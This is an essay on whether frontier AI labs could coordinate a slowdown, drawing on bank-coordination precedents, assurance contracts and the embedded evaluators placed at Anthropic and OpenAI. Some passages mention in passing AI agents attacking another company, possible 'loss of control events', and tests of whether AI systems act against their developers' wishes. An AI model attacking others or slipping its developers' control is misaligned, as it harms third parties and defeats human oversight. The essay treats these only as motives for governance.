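A LessWrong commenter, Roger Dearnaley, used rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks worse, but continuing doesn't guarantee that Anthropic gets there first. If it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67% if it continues and 60% if it stops and nothing else changes. Stopping is therefore better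 if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about seven percentage points, by slowing the race or persuading governments to act.

Häggström and Amodei probably disagree about how large that effect would be, and they may also disagree about the 80%. If the leaders of several labs each think their own lab is the safest, all of them will keep going, even though at most one of them is right.

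Lifland objects that slowing down within the United States is not enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei, who also wants talks with China, calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

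They also prefer different methods of slowing down. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that labs spend on AI research, but he would rather block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities, because that rewards labs for making AI safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. He supports letting the government block dangerous models, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for the government to avoid disputed judgement calls.

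### Was anyone punished for slowing down?

None of these slowdowns led to a visible loss of investors or customers. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, according to a report in The Information that Axios cites, though another investor told the outlet that the company's warnings were credible. But most of the delays were short, and the labs mostly protected the products that customers already used. No lab fell a full generation of models behind its rivals. The cases therefore suggest that a lab can slow down at least somewhat, but they provide very little evidence about what would happen to one that stopped for a year.

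Of these cases, the November delay is the best test of reputational herding. A leader who mainly feared being the only one to stop should have avoided the delay, even with a comfortable lead, while one who cared about profit or safety could give up a little of that lead. Amodei acted more like the second. The test is imperfect because OpenAI had already stopped twice. Dearnaley estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. If so, Anthropic could lose as much time without standing out much.

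A pause is probably easier to defend after an incident than before one. Once agents have attacked another company, everyone can see the reason for stopping, and a leader no longer has to ask people to trust his private judgement. In the invented example about sharing blame, a lab whose rivals pressed on held back only if it put the chance of harm above 29%, so an incident that raised its estimate from 10% to 40% would make it stop. A lab also has to find out what went wrong before it can safely continue, so a pause after an incident is weaker evidence of its willingness to give up an advantage than a pause before one.

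A lab that stops without an incident can look as if it is hiding one. Banks that cut their lending in good times run a similar risk. Amodei took care to say that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused his training delay. Lotz (2026) reported both the delay and this denial in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

When the labs announced their summer pauses, the pseudonymous commentator Roon asked them to stop next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Waiting for an incident makes a pause easier to justify, but it works only for dangers that first cause accidents small enough to recover from.

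## How have banks been brought to hold back together?

Banks have occasionally acted together on terms that officials pressed on them, whereas frontier labs slowed down in 2026 one at a time, each on its own terms. In 1982 and 2009 officials wanted banks to keep their money in countries in trouble, and in 2013 they wanted banks to hold back from making risky loans. Each time, a bank's best choice depended on what the other banks did.

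### The loan to Mexico

By August 1982 Mexico's government could not make the payments due on its foreign debt. It had borrowed heavily because it expected oil prices to keep rising, but they fell. More than 500 foreign banks had lent to the country. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, negotiated a loan that required Mexico to cut its budget deficit by about half. But Jacques de Larosière, the IMF's managing director, feared that the banks, especially the smaller ones, would use the official money to recover their own.

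Normally the IMF would have estimated how much the banks were likely to lend and approved its loan on that assumption. De Larosière broke with this practice, according to *The Mexican Crisis*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. On 16 November he met representatives of 17 large banks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Mexico needed about $8.25 billion for 1983, of which the IMF would provide $1.3 billion and governments about $2 billion. The banks had to lend the remaining $5 billion. The IMF's board planned to vote on 23 December, and de Larosière told the bankers he would postpone the vote unless he had their written commitments by 15 December.

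A week earlier, at a conference in Philadelphia, he had tried a softer approach, telling leading bankers that they would have to keep lending and that all banks must take part. His audience seems to have taken this as a general call for cooperation. In New York he named a sum and a date and said what he would do if the banks refused, which sent "shock waves through the banking community". The lab leaders' statements of September 2026 were closer to the Philadelphia speech.

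Banks had a reason to lend more to Mexico even though it couldn't pay its debts. Its public sector owed them about $10 billion in interest for 1983, and they had almost no chance of getting it without the IMF program. If they lent $5 billion, they would in effect pay half of the interest themselves and receive the other half from Mexico.

This made sense for the banks as a group but not for each bank separately. Suppose Mexico owed a small bank $2 million in interest and the bank's share of the new loan was $1 million. If the package went through, the bank would have $1 million more in cash that year if it had joined and $2 million more if it had stayed out. If the package collapsed, it would get nothing either way. Counting only that year's cash, the bank should have joined only if joining more than doubled the chance of success, and one small bank among 500 could hardly expect that.

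The organizers tried to make every bank feel necessary. De Larosière first wanted each to increase its lending to Mexico by 9%, which would have left room for some to refuse. The large banks objected that small banks would leave if they knew they weren't needed, and the two sides settled on 7%. If 7% from every bank would raise $5 billion, 9% would have raised $6.4 billion, and banks with more than a fifth of the loans could have stayed out without causing a shortfall.

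They also needed a rule for going ahead before everyone had signed. De Larosière proposed that the IMF act once banks had pledged a "critical mass" of 95% of the money. The banks wanted something nearer 70%, and they agreed on 90%, or $4.5 billion, by 23 December. Signed pledges came to only $4.32 billion, or 86%, that day, but he went ahead because other agreements were on their way. The total did not reach $5 billion until 15 March 1983, when the last of 526 banks signed. Some small banks never joined, and a few large ones lent extra to make up the difference.

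The 25 largest lenders supplied just over $2 billion and the next 75 about $2 billion more, so the organizers had to sign up over 400 banks for the last $1 billion. The threshold alone probably didn't persuade the smallest of them, since their refusal would not have stopped the package. The large banks evidently had the same doubt, because they asked for regulators' help. Officials in the main lending countries then urged their own banks to take part, and Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman, announced that supervisors would not criticize new loans that supported an IMF program. A banker who lent more to Mexico could now tell his board that the IMF had asked for the loan, his supervisor had approved of it and hundreds of other banks were lending too.

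Japanese bankers especially needed that kind of cover. Japan's banks had lent Mexico more than those of any country except the United States, but by mid-January they had pledged very little. Their executives faced growing criticism at home and could not be sure that their boards would back them. According to the IMF's history, they were always willing to join if the other banks did. They feared that if they committed too early, small American and European banks would stay out and leave them with more of the risk. They moved only in February, after reasonably firm assurances that the others would share it. This looks partly like a fear of being wrong alone, but a larger share of a bad loan would also have cost their banks money.

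The package prevented a default and was profitable for the banks. The journalist Hobart Rowen calculated that fees and higher interest on the new loan and the rescheduled debt would cost Mexico about $800 million. The package did not end the region's debt crisis, which lasted through the 1980s.

### The Vienna Initiative

Western European banks had financed a lending boom in central and eastern Europe through local subsidiaries. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, each bank had a reason to withdraw money before the others did. But if they all withdrew, currencies would fall, borrowers would default and the subsidiaries would lose much of their value, so the banks faced something close to a coordination game.

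On 27 November 2008, six of the banks themselves wrote to the European Commission and the chair of the G20 group of large economies to urge coordinated action. In early 2009, the Vienna Initiative brought the banks together with the IMF, the European Commission, development banks, and governments and supervisors from western and eastern Europe. *The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism to Disrupt the Banking Doom Loop* (Glocker and Url, 2025) notes that only 17 of the many foreign banks in the region took part.

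The banks made a separate promise for each country receiving official support. They would maintain their overall exposure, meaning the money they had at stake in the local subsidiary, and add capital if a stress test showed that the subsidiary needed it. In Hungary, six parent banks declared their commitment in May 2009 and signed a letter of intent at the end of the year, according to *European Bank Co-ordination Initiative* by Magyar Nemzeti Bank, the country's central bank. The promise was somewhat flexible because it took account of whether there were enough sound loans to make, and in a recession a bank could argue that there weren't.

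Mark Allen writes in a chapter of the European Investment Bank's *Ten years of the Vienna Initiative* (2019) that the banks would have preferred one promise for the whole region, so that they could move money between countries. Officials refused because it would have been nearly impossible to tell whether a bank was keeping its promise in any one country. Allen also writes that the IMF and other official lenders tied their loans to the signing of the letters, though the arrangements varied and stayed informal in Latvia. The development banks also offered €24.5 billion to support the parent banks and their customers. According to Glocker and Url, a bank could get this money only if it signed, accepted close monitoring and strengthened its subsidiaries.

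When the participants reviewed the results in September 2009, the banks' exposure had fallen somewhat in Hungary and Latvia, held roughly steady in Romania and Serbia, and risen in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The commitments lapsed as each country's official program ended. By then, the pressure to withdraw had eased.

These figures do not show what the promises themselves achieved. *Taming the herd?* (De Haas, Korniyenko and colleagues, 2015) used data on more than 350 banks in the region to compare those whose parents had signed with those whose parents had not, and with locally owned banks. Both foreign and local banks cut their lending sharply in the crisis, but the signers' lending was relatively stable. The study found no evidence for the worry that a bank that promised to keep its money in Romania would take it out of a country where it had promised nothing.

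The main difficulty in judging the letters' effect is that banks chose whether to sign. A bank that made much of its profit in eastern Europe had good reasons to sign and to keep lending anyway, so the letters may get credit for lending that would have happened without them. But Glocker and Url found that banks with weaker balance sheets were more likely to join. Weak banks would normally cut their lending more than strong ones, which makes the signers' steady lending more impressive. Signers also had access to the official money, however, and the effect of the promise is hard to separate from that of the money. Boris Vujčić, the head of Croatia's central bank and chairman of the initiative, concedes in the European Investment Bank's volume that nobody will ever know what would have happened without the initiative.

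Investors may have been herding too. Glocker and Url studied the daily share prices of 55 western European banks: 15 that joined the initiative, 15 that were active in eastern Europe but did not join, and 25 that had no business there. After removing the effects of global and national market movements, they found signs that investors had been treating the future participants as a bloc and selling them together. These signs weakened when the initiative announced its measures. A bank in that position can do little to restore confidence by itself, because investors can't easily tell it apart from the others. A joint promise checked by an outside body may be more convincing.

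This interpretation is plausible, but the share prices could also have moved together because the banks had lent to similar borrowers, and the official money may have reassured investors more than the promises did.

### The American guidance on leveraged loans

The third attempt was much closer to a slowdown. In March 2013 the three main American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged loans. The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Leveraged loans are loans to heavily indebted companies, and Charles Prince had wanted regulators to restrain them in 2007. The market for them had grown quickly since the financial crisis, and lenders were accepting weaker terms.

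This time the regulators told the banks what to avoid, in fairly loose language, and the banks promised nothing. In most industries, for example, a loan would raise concerns if it left a company with debt of more than six times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Compliance was easy to see because examiners already reviewed large loans that several banks had made together. If a bank ignored the examiners, they could criticize its loans or give it a lower rating.

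Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators issued clarifications. The main clarification, a list of FAQs, came in November 2014, about twenty months after the guidance.

Bankers' slow response to the first version of the guidance has two possible explanations. Many of them may have wanted the business, since the guidance should have been enough for anyone who privately wanted to stop and lacked only an excuse. Or they may have wanted to stop but found the guidance too vague to serve as an excuse. A banker who turned down a loan at six and a half times earnings could not tell his shareholders that the rules forbade it, particularly if a rival read the same words and made the loan. The delay shows that a common instruction may do little until everyone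 knows exactly what it requires.

When the large banks did cut back, leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds and finance companies, which the guidance did not cover. This movement of a restricted activity to parties outside the restriction is called leakage. Kim and colleagues also found that the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

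| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risky loans made by banks | 80 | 50 |
| Risky loans made by nonbanks | 20 | 45 |
| All risky loans | 100 | 95 |
| Banks' loans to those nonbanks | 10 | 25 |
| Banks' total exposure | 90 | 75 |

The banks cut their own risky lending by 30, but total risky lending falls by only 5 because other lenders offset five sixths of the cut. The banks' exposure falls by 15, half the reduction in their own loan books. They are somewhat safer than that figure implies, because the nonbanks' owners would take the first losses.

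Whether the guidance worked therefore depends on its purpose. It probably made the large banks safer but did much less to reduce risky lending as a whole. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks used laxer lending policies than banks, so the loans that moved to nonbanks were not obviously worse. The total risk matters more for frontier AI, because a dangerous system is just as dangerous if it comes from a lab that made no promise.

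The guidance did not last. In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it counted as a rule and that the regulators should have submitted it to Congress. A few months later the head of the OCC, Joseph Otting, said banks should be free to make the leveraged loans they wanted as long as they could manage them safely. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew from the guidance in December 2025. Their complaints included that it was too restrictive and that it had pushed lending out of the regulated banks, a shift that had already weakened the restriction.

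### Why the banks went along

Officials in all three cases could withhold something the banks wanted. In Mexico, they could withhold the IMF loan, without which the banks would have lost their interest payments. In eastern Europe, they could withhold support for the countries where the banks had invested, as well as cheap funding for the banks themselves. American supervisors could withhold their approval. A government that wanted frontier labs to slow down together would need to be able to withhold something the labs valued as much.

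Having few banks to coordinate also helped. The Vienna Initiative needed only 17, and the American guidance mattered mainly to a few large ones. Mexico's package needed hundreds, but 100 of them supplied four fifths of the money, and the organizers spent much of their effort on the others. There are fewer frontier labs than banks in any of these cases, which should make the labs easier to bring together.

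Pledges by AI labs to slow down would be harder to check than pledges by banks. A bank already has to record its exposure to Mexico or Hungary in money, and it is clear whether it has signed a pledge. The pace of AI research has no comparable measure. Even though bank exposure can be measured in money, the organizers of the Vienna Initiative replaced a flexible regional promise with narrower ones that they could verify.

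An instruction to all the banks also gives each manager an excuse, like the one bankers had for lending more to Mexico. If reputational herding keeps the labs moving at the same pace, the same fear of standing out could lead them to comply with a joint request to slow down. But we can't tell from the banking cases how much such an excuse matters by itself, because the officials always changed the financial consequences as well.

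The structure of the banks' incentives matters more than any of this. In eastern Europe, a bank that expected the others to stay had good reason to stay too, so fairly loose promises seem to have been enough. In Mexico, a small bank did better by staying out even if the others joined, so the organizers had to press small banks hard to sign. American banks faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma, since another lender could earn the fees on any loan a bank refused. They responded only to specific demands from supervisors who could penalize them, and even then much of the business moved elsewhere.

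Only the American guidance called for banks to give up profitable growth. The promises about Mexico and eastern Europe kept banks lending where they already had money at stake, which helped protect that money. A slowdown in AI would be more like the guidance, unless the labs came to see the race as a threat to what they had already built.

The banks were also risking only money, and one bank's money could replace another's. When some small banks refused to lend to Mexico, larger ones covered the gap. But if one frontier lab keeps racing, the others can't remove the danger by slowing down twice as much. Officials also had room to make mistakes. De Larosière went ahead $180 million short of his own threshold, and American regulators had twenty months to find out that their first instructions were too vague.

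## How could a promise to slow down if others do be designed?

In 1982 the IMF made its loan to Mexico conditional on the banks lending too. Frontier labs could make a similar arrangement among themselves without waiting for an official to impose one. Each lab would make a conditional commitment, a promise to act if and only if specified others do. Economists use the term "assurance contract" for a set of pledges that bind only once a stated number of parties have signed.

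### Why hockey players went without helmets

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, a hockey player for the Boston Bruins. Few professionals wore helmets then, and *Newsweek* looked into why. Some players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one because the other guys didn't. He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them." Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing one no matter what anybody said. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973), which tells this story, notes that television viewers in Boston knew Awrey still wasn't wearing one.

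Schelling studied choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way, including coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas. The player who wanted the league to decide seems to have been in a coordination game, since he only needed to be assured that others would wear helmets too. A player who believed that helmets slowed him down was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and would have been tempted to take his off as soon as his opponents put theirs on.

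A rule also changes how a choice looks. Schelling notes that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. A joint pledge could likewise let a lab slow down without seeming to have fallen behind or to be hiding an accident.

The National Hockey League did not require helmets until 1979, and then only for new players. By that time most players already wore them. So the habit spread largely without a rule, but it took about ten years.

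### A pledge among four labs

Suppose each of four labs gains 1 for every lab that slows down, including itself, and pays 3 if it slows down itself.

| Other labs that slow | This lab slows | This lab races |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 3 |

Whatever the others do, a lab gets 2 more by racing than by slowing. All four labs therefore race and get nothing, although each would get 1 if they all slowed. If two labs slowed together, each would lose 1, and three would break even, so the smallest group that gains by slowing, which Schelling calls *k*, is all four.

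Now suppose each lab can sign a binding pledge saying "I slow only if all four do". If the other three sign, the last lab gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal releases everyone. If another lab refuses, nobody slows and the signers lose nothing. No lab can race while the others slow down, so none has a reason to refuse in the hope of a free ride.

With a threshold of three, the pledge is easier to trigger but more tempting to avoid. Once three labs have signed, the fourth gets 3 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it stays out. The three signers break even, and each would rather have been the fourth. If each lab lost 2.5 by slowing instead of 3, the three signers would get 0.5 each, so the pledge would benefit them even with one lab outside it.

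Labs can also spoil a deal by committing too early. If three slow down unconditionally, the fourth has no reason to follow. Schelling points out that such a group can still threaten to disband unless the others join. The all-four pledge makes that threat automatic.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains why even an all-or-nothing pledge may fail. His example is a town that must build a dike six feet high before a flood. Someone who works while the others stay home loses 100. If everybody works, each gets 900, but a person who stays home while the others finish the dike gets 950. People may therefore stay home because they fear their work will be wasted or because they hope others will do it for them. The mayor can remove the fear by starting work only if enough people turn up, and can also remove the hope by starting only if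 everybody does.

But if you expect even one neighbor to stay home, you have no reason to walk to the town hall. If everyone thinks this way, nobody comes and the town floods. A lab leader who expects one rival to refuse may see no point in signing the promise, especially if signing would raise awkward questions from investors.

### Paying labs to sign

Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays those who sign if too few others do. Suppose a foundation promises that if the all-four pledge fails, it will pay 0.5 to every lab that signed.

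| | This lab signs | This lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The other three all sign | 1 | 0 |
| At least one of them refuses | 0.5 | 0 |

Signing is now better for a lab whatever it expects its rivals to do. If all four labs see this, they all sign, and the foundation pays nothing. If one refuses, the foundation pays 1.5.

Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Without a bonus, each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. In theory any bonus above zero is enough, but in practice it would have to outweigh whatever trouble a lab leader expects from signing.

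The mechanism works less well if the organizer doesn't know how much people value the result. Tabarrok's paper considers a large group in which each person's value is private and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a known maximum. A profit-seeking organizer then does best by requiring about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds only about half the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts usually can't raise much money because it's hard to find many people who value the result above some minimum.

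There are few frontier labs, but one unwilling leader is enough to block a pledge that needs them all. If he would rather race than see all four labs slow down, the payment won't persuade him to sign unless he can collect it without a slowdown. The other three, knowing he will refuse, can sign, collect their money and carry on racing. The foundation would then have paid three labs without learning whether they wanted to slow down.

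### Letting each lab name its own condition

A pledge with one fixed threshold also fails if the organizer guesses it wrong. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let each person choose their own threshold by sending a message of the form "I will contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total". Each person can change their message from round to round.

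Suppose each of four labs names the smallest number of labs, counting itself, that must slow down together for it to take part. An organizer then looks for the largest group whose conditions can all be met. If the labs name 2, 3, 3 and 4, all four must slow down, because together they meet every condition. If the lab that named 4 had refused to take part, the other three would still have slowed down, because none of them asked for more than three. But if three labs name 2, 3 and 4 and the fourth refuses to take part, nobody slows down. Three labs are too few for the one that named 4. Without it, there are too few for the lab that named 3, and then too few for the lab that named 2.

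A person can choose a number that ensures contributing won't leave him worse off. In the four-lab example, a lab that names 3 or 4 can't end up worse off than if everyone had raced. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people stick to such safe messages and keep adjusting them to do better, the process can settle only where nobody could gain without someone else losing. They tested this in laboratory experiments, first with people who knew that everyone valued the project equally, and then with people who valued it differently and knew only their own valuation. In both cases, every stable outcome matched the prediction. People also contributed significantly more than in a comparison game without conditions.

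The participants didn't have to worry about broken promises, since the experiment automatically carried out whatever their messages implied. Labs would need someone to collect the messages and some way to hold the senders to them. An intermediary could keep secret how many others each leader required until it found a group whose conditions were all met. A leader willing to slow down if two others did could then say so without weakening his negotiating position.

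*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the idea to partial contributions, with each participant offering a certain amount if the total reaches a certain level. A lab could offer to cut the computing power it spends on AI research by 10% if the whole group cut by 10%, and by 30% if the group cut by 25%. Labs could then start with a small slowdown to test whether the others kept their word.

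### What reputation does to the pledge

Now suppose observers impose a penalty of 2.5 on any lab that is the only one to slow down or the only one to race.

| Other labs that slow | This lab slows | This lab races |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |
| Three | 1 | 0.5 |

If the other three labs race, a lab that slows down loses 4.5, more than twice as much as before. If the other three slow down, a lab that races gets 0.5 instead of 1, so it has no reason to break away. Everyone racing and everyone slowing down are therefore both stable outcomes. A leader who thinks the other three will either all slow down or all race needs to be more than 90% sure that they will slow down before he does the same. As in the game with two labs, the fear of standing out makes a slowdown harder to start but easier to maintain.

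A conditional pledge is useful here because no signer has to slow down first. Reputation also makes a threshold of three signers more practical. Once three labs have signed, the fourth gets 1 by joining and 0.5 by racing alone, so it joins. The labs could therefore begin without waiting for every signature.

This works only if the fourth lab would stand alone. If its investors compare it with other companies that never signed, it won't lose the 2.5. Two labs could also leave together, so that neither is alone and each gets 2. Observers also can't punish racing they don't see, so a lab that races secretly while the others slow gets the full 3 if it isn't caught. If it has a chance *q* of being caught, cheating is worth 3 − 2.5*q* on average, compared with 1 for honesty. Fear for its reputation will keep it honest only if that chance is above 80%.

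### What would the labs have to write down?

The September statements gave a direction but almost none of the details a rival would need before relying on them. The table compares vague terms with ones an outsider could check. The figures on the right are illustrative.

| Part of the pledge | Vague | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Slower progress | A cap on computing power for AI research, or a 60-day wait before a new model helps to build the next |
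| Signatories | The whole industry | Four named labs |
| Trigger | If the risks grow too large | A date, or an incident of a listed kind |
| Length | As long as necessary | Six months, renewable |
| Exit | Whenever a lab sees fit | 30 days' public notice |
| Penalty | Embarrassment | Loss of a deposit |
| Verification | Each lab's own reports | Evaluators inside every lab that signed |

The limit is probably the hardest part to write. Evaluators can count computing power, but better methods let a lab do more research with the same amount, so a fixed cap grows looser over time. A waiting period depends on deciding which models count as new. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. When Lifland estimated how much time a 60- to 90-day wait would gain, he assumed it applied to every improvement,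 however small, which he called generous. Amodei also wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. That standard is closer to what people care about, but two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether a company has met it.

Which labs must sign a pledge to slow down depends on how outsiders affect the signers. Schelling contrasts a lighthouse with a whaling quota. A few shipowners can share the cost of a lighthouse and benefit from it however many others use it for free. But if enough ships hunt whales without limit, the others can't save the stock by limiting their own catch. If the main danger from AI comes from the single most advanced system, a pledge must include every lab close to the frontier but can leave out labs years behind.

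The penalty has to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. In the original four-lab example, which includes no loss from standing alone, a lab gains 2 by cheating while the others slow. A deposit of just over 2 removes the temptation if cheaters are always caught. If they are caught only half the time, the deposit must be more than 4. Labs that have promised most of their money to chip suppliers may not be able to set aside a large enough deposit.

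The promise could require labs to give notice before leaving, to protect those that stay. If a lab can leave overnight, its rivals will worry that it has already prepared to race. A notice period longer than the time needed to start a large training run would let rivals respond before the departing lab gained much of a lead. Too long a period may discourage labs from signing, so a short, renewable pledge is probably easier to agree on than a long one with many exceptions.

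### Could evaluators tell whether a lab had slowed?

Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise about pace, because they could see training as well as finished models. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems act against their developers' wishes, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Using the Hugging Face attack as its example, it argues that tests just before release could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. A lab that broke a promise to slow down would also do so long before releasing anything.

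Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators quite different terms in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

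OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project with limits on what its team may see. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

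| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the lab can keep out of reports | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
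| Right to explain how redactions affected the findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Altman's promise to match Anthropic was a small conditional commitment. The two companies ended up with different arrangements because neither had defined "employee-level access" beforehand. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he is glad OpenAI is running the pilot without being forced to. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as keeping its promises under the White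 House accord and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September.

The restriction on models used only inside OpenAI is the worst one for a pledge about pace, because those are the models a lab would use to speed up its own research. Transluce may study at least one of these models, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its full findings, but the public and rival labs will not.

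Anthropic's terms also leave rivals with little to check for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how much AI was speeding up the lab's research, which is almost exactly what the parties to a pacing agreement would need to know. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, and it will apply to nearly all the evidence about pace.

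METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. The overall rate of progress would therefore make a poor limit for a pledge, because an honest lab and an honest evaluator could disagree about whether the lab had exceeded it. Computing power and waiting periods are cruder limits, but an evaluator could say whether a lab had kept to them without revealing how the lab does its research. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the same evaluator worked inside every lab that signed, it could apply one standard to all of them, though each lab would have to trust it not to pass secrets to the others.

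Technology may reduce the need for that trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The test ran inside a secure computing enclave, so Google did not see the questions and AVERI did not see the model's weights. Both sides approved the code beforehand, and the hardware confirmed that the approved code was what ran. The test covered only a modest model's answers to safety questions, and confirming that a lab has no hidden training run would be much harder. But it suggests that labs could prove some things to each other without revealing what they most want to protect.

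### Bank examiners with the law behind them

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that this sort of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. A lab that invited its evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Karpf expects pay to further weaken the evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn much less will eventually apply to work there, and that those who earn as much will probably be getting their money from the industry. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

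Anthropic partly concedes the point about money. It says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

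Legal power would help evaluators mainly when a lab wanted to cheat. It doesn't guarantee that they notice a problem, since Citigroup's supervisors had legal power and still missed the losses that led to Charles Prince's resignation. A voluntary pledge could partly make up for the lack of legal power. The labs could agree that any signatory that removes its evaluators, or refuses them something they need to check the limit, has left the pledge, which frees the others from it. The evaluators still couldn't fine anyone, but a lab that got rid of them would lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint.

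### Conditional promises already on paper

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one of the oldest conditional promises in the industry. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It leaves the details to later agreements and doesn't say who decides whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or is ahead.

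By January 2026 Amodei was saying that AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years. OpenAI did not offer to stop competing with Anthropic. But it didn't plainly break its promise, since it could say that Anthropic was no closer to AGI than OpenAI was, or that Anthropic didn't have the right values. A company can always find a reason like this if it alone judges whether the condition has been met.

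Other conditional clauses let a lab become less careful. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allowed it to relax its requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly what it was doing, and that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

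A lab could promise to be careful unless a rival is careless, or to be careful if its rivals are. These promises are logically much the same, but they differ in practice when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. Under the first promise, a lab stays careful until it has evidence against a rival, while under the second it keeps racing until it has evidence that its rivals have slowed. Labs hide most of their work, so this default matters a great deal. The weakness of the first promise is that one careless company can release all the others from it. If each lab then matches its least careful competitor, they can all end up with weak safeguards without any breaking its own rules.

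Campaigners have asked for a conditional pause. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies did too. In March 2026 marchers in San Francisco made a similar demand of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A leader who says competition forces him to move fast should find this demand hard to refuse. Hassabis's answer at Davos, "I think so", came close to accepting it. But he was replying to a hypothetical question, and he did not say which companies would have to join or how he would know that they had stopped.

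### When a condition is an excuse

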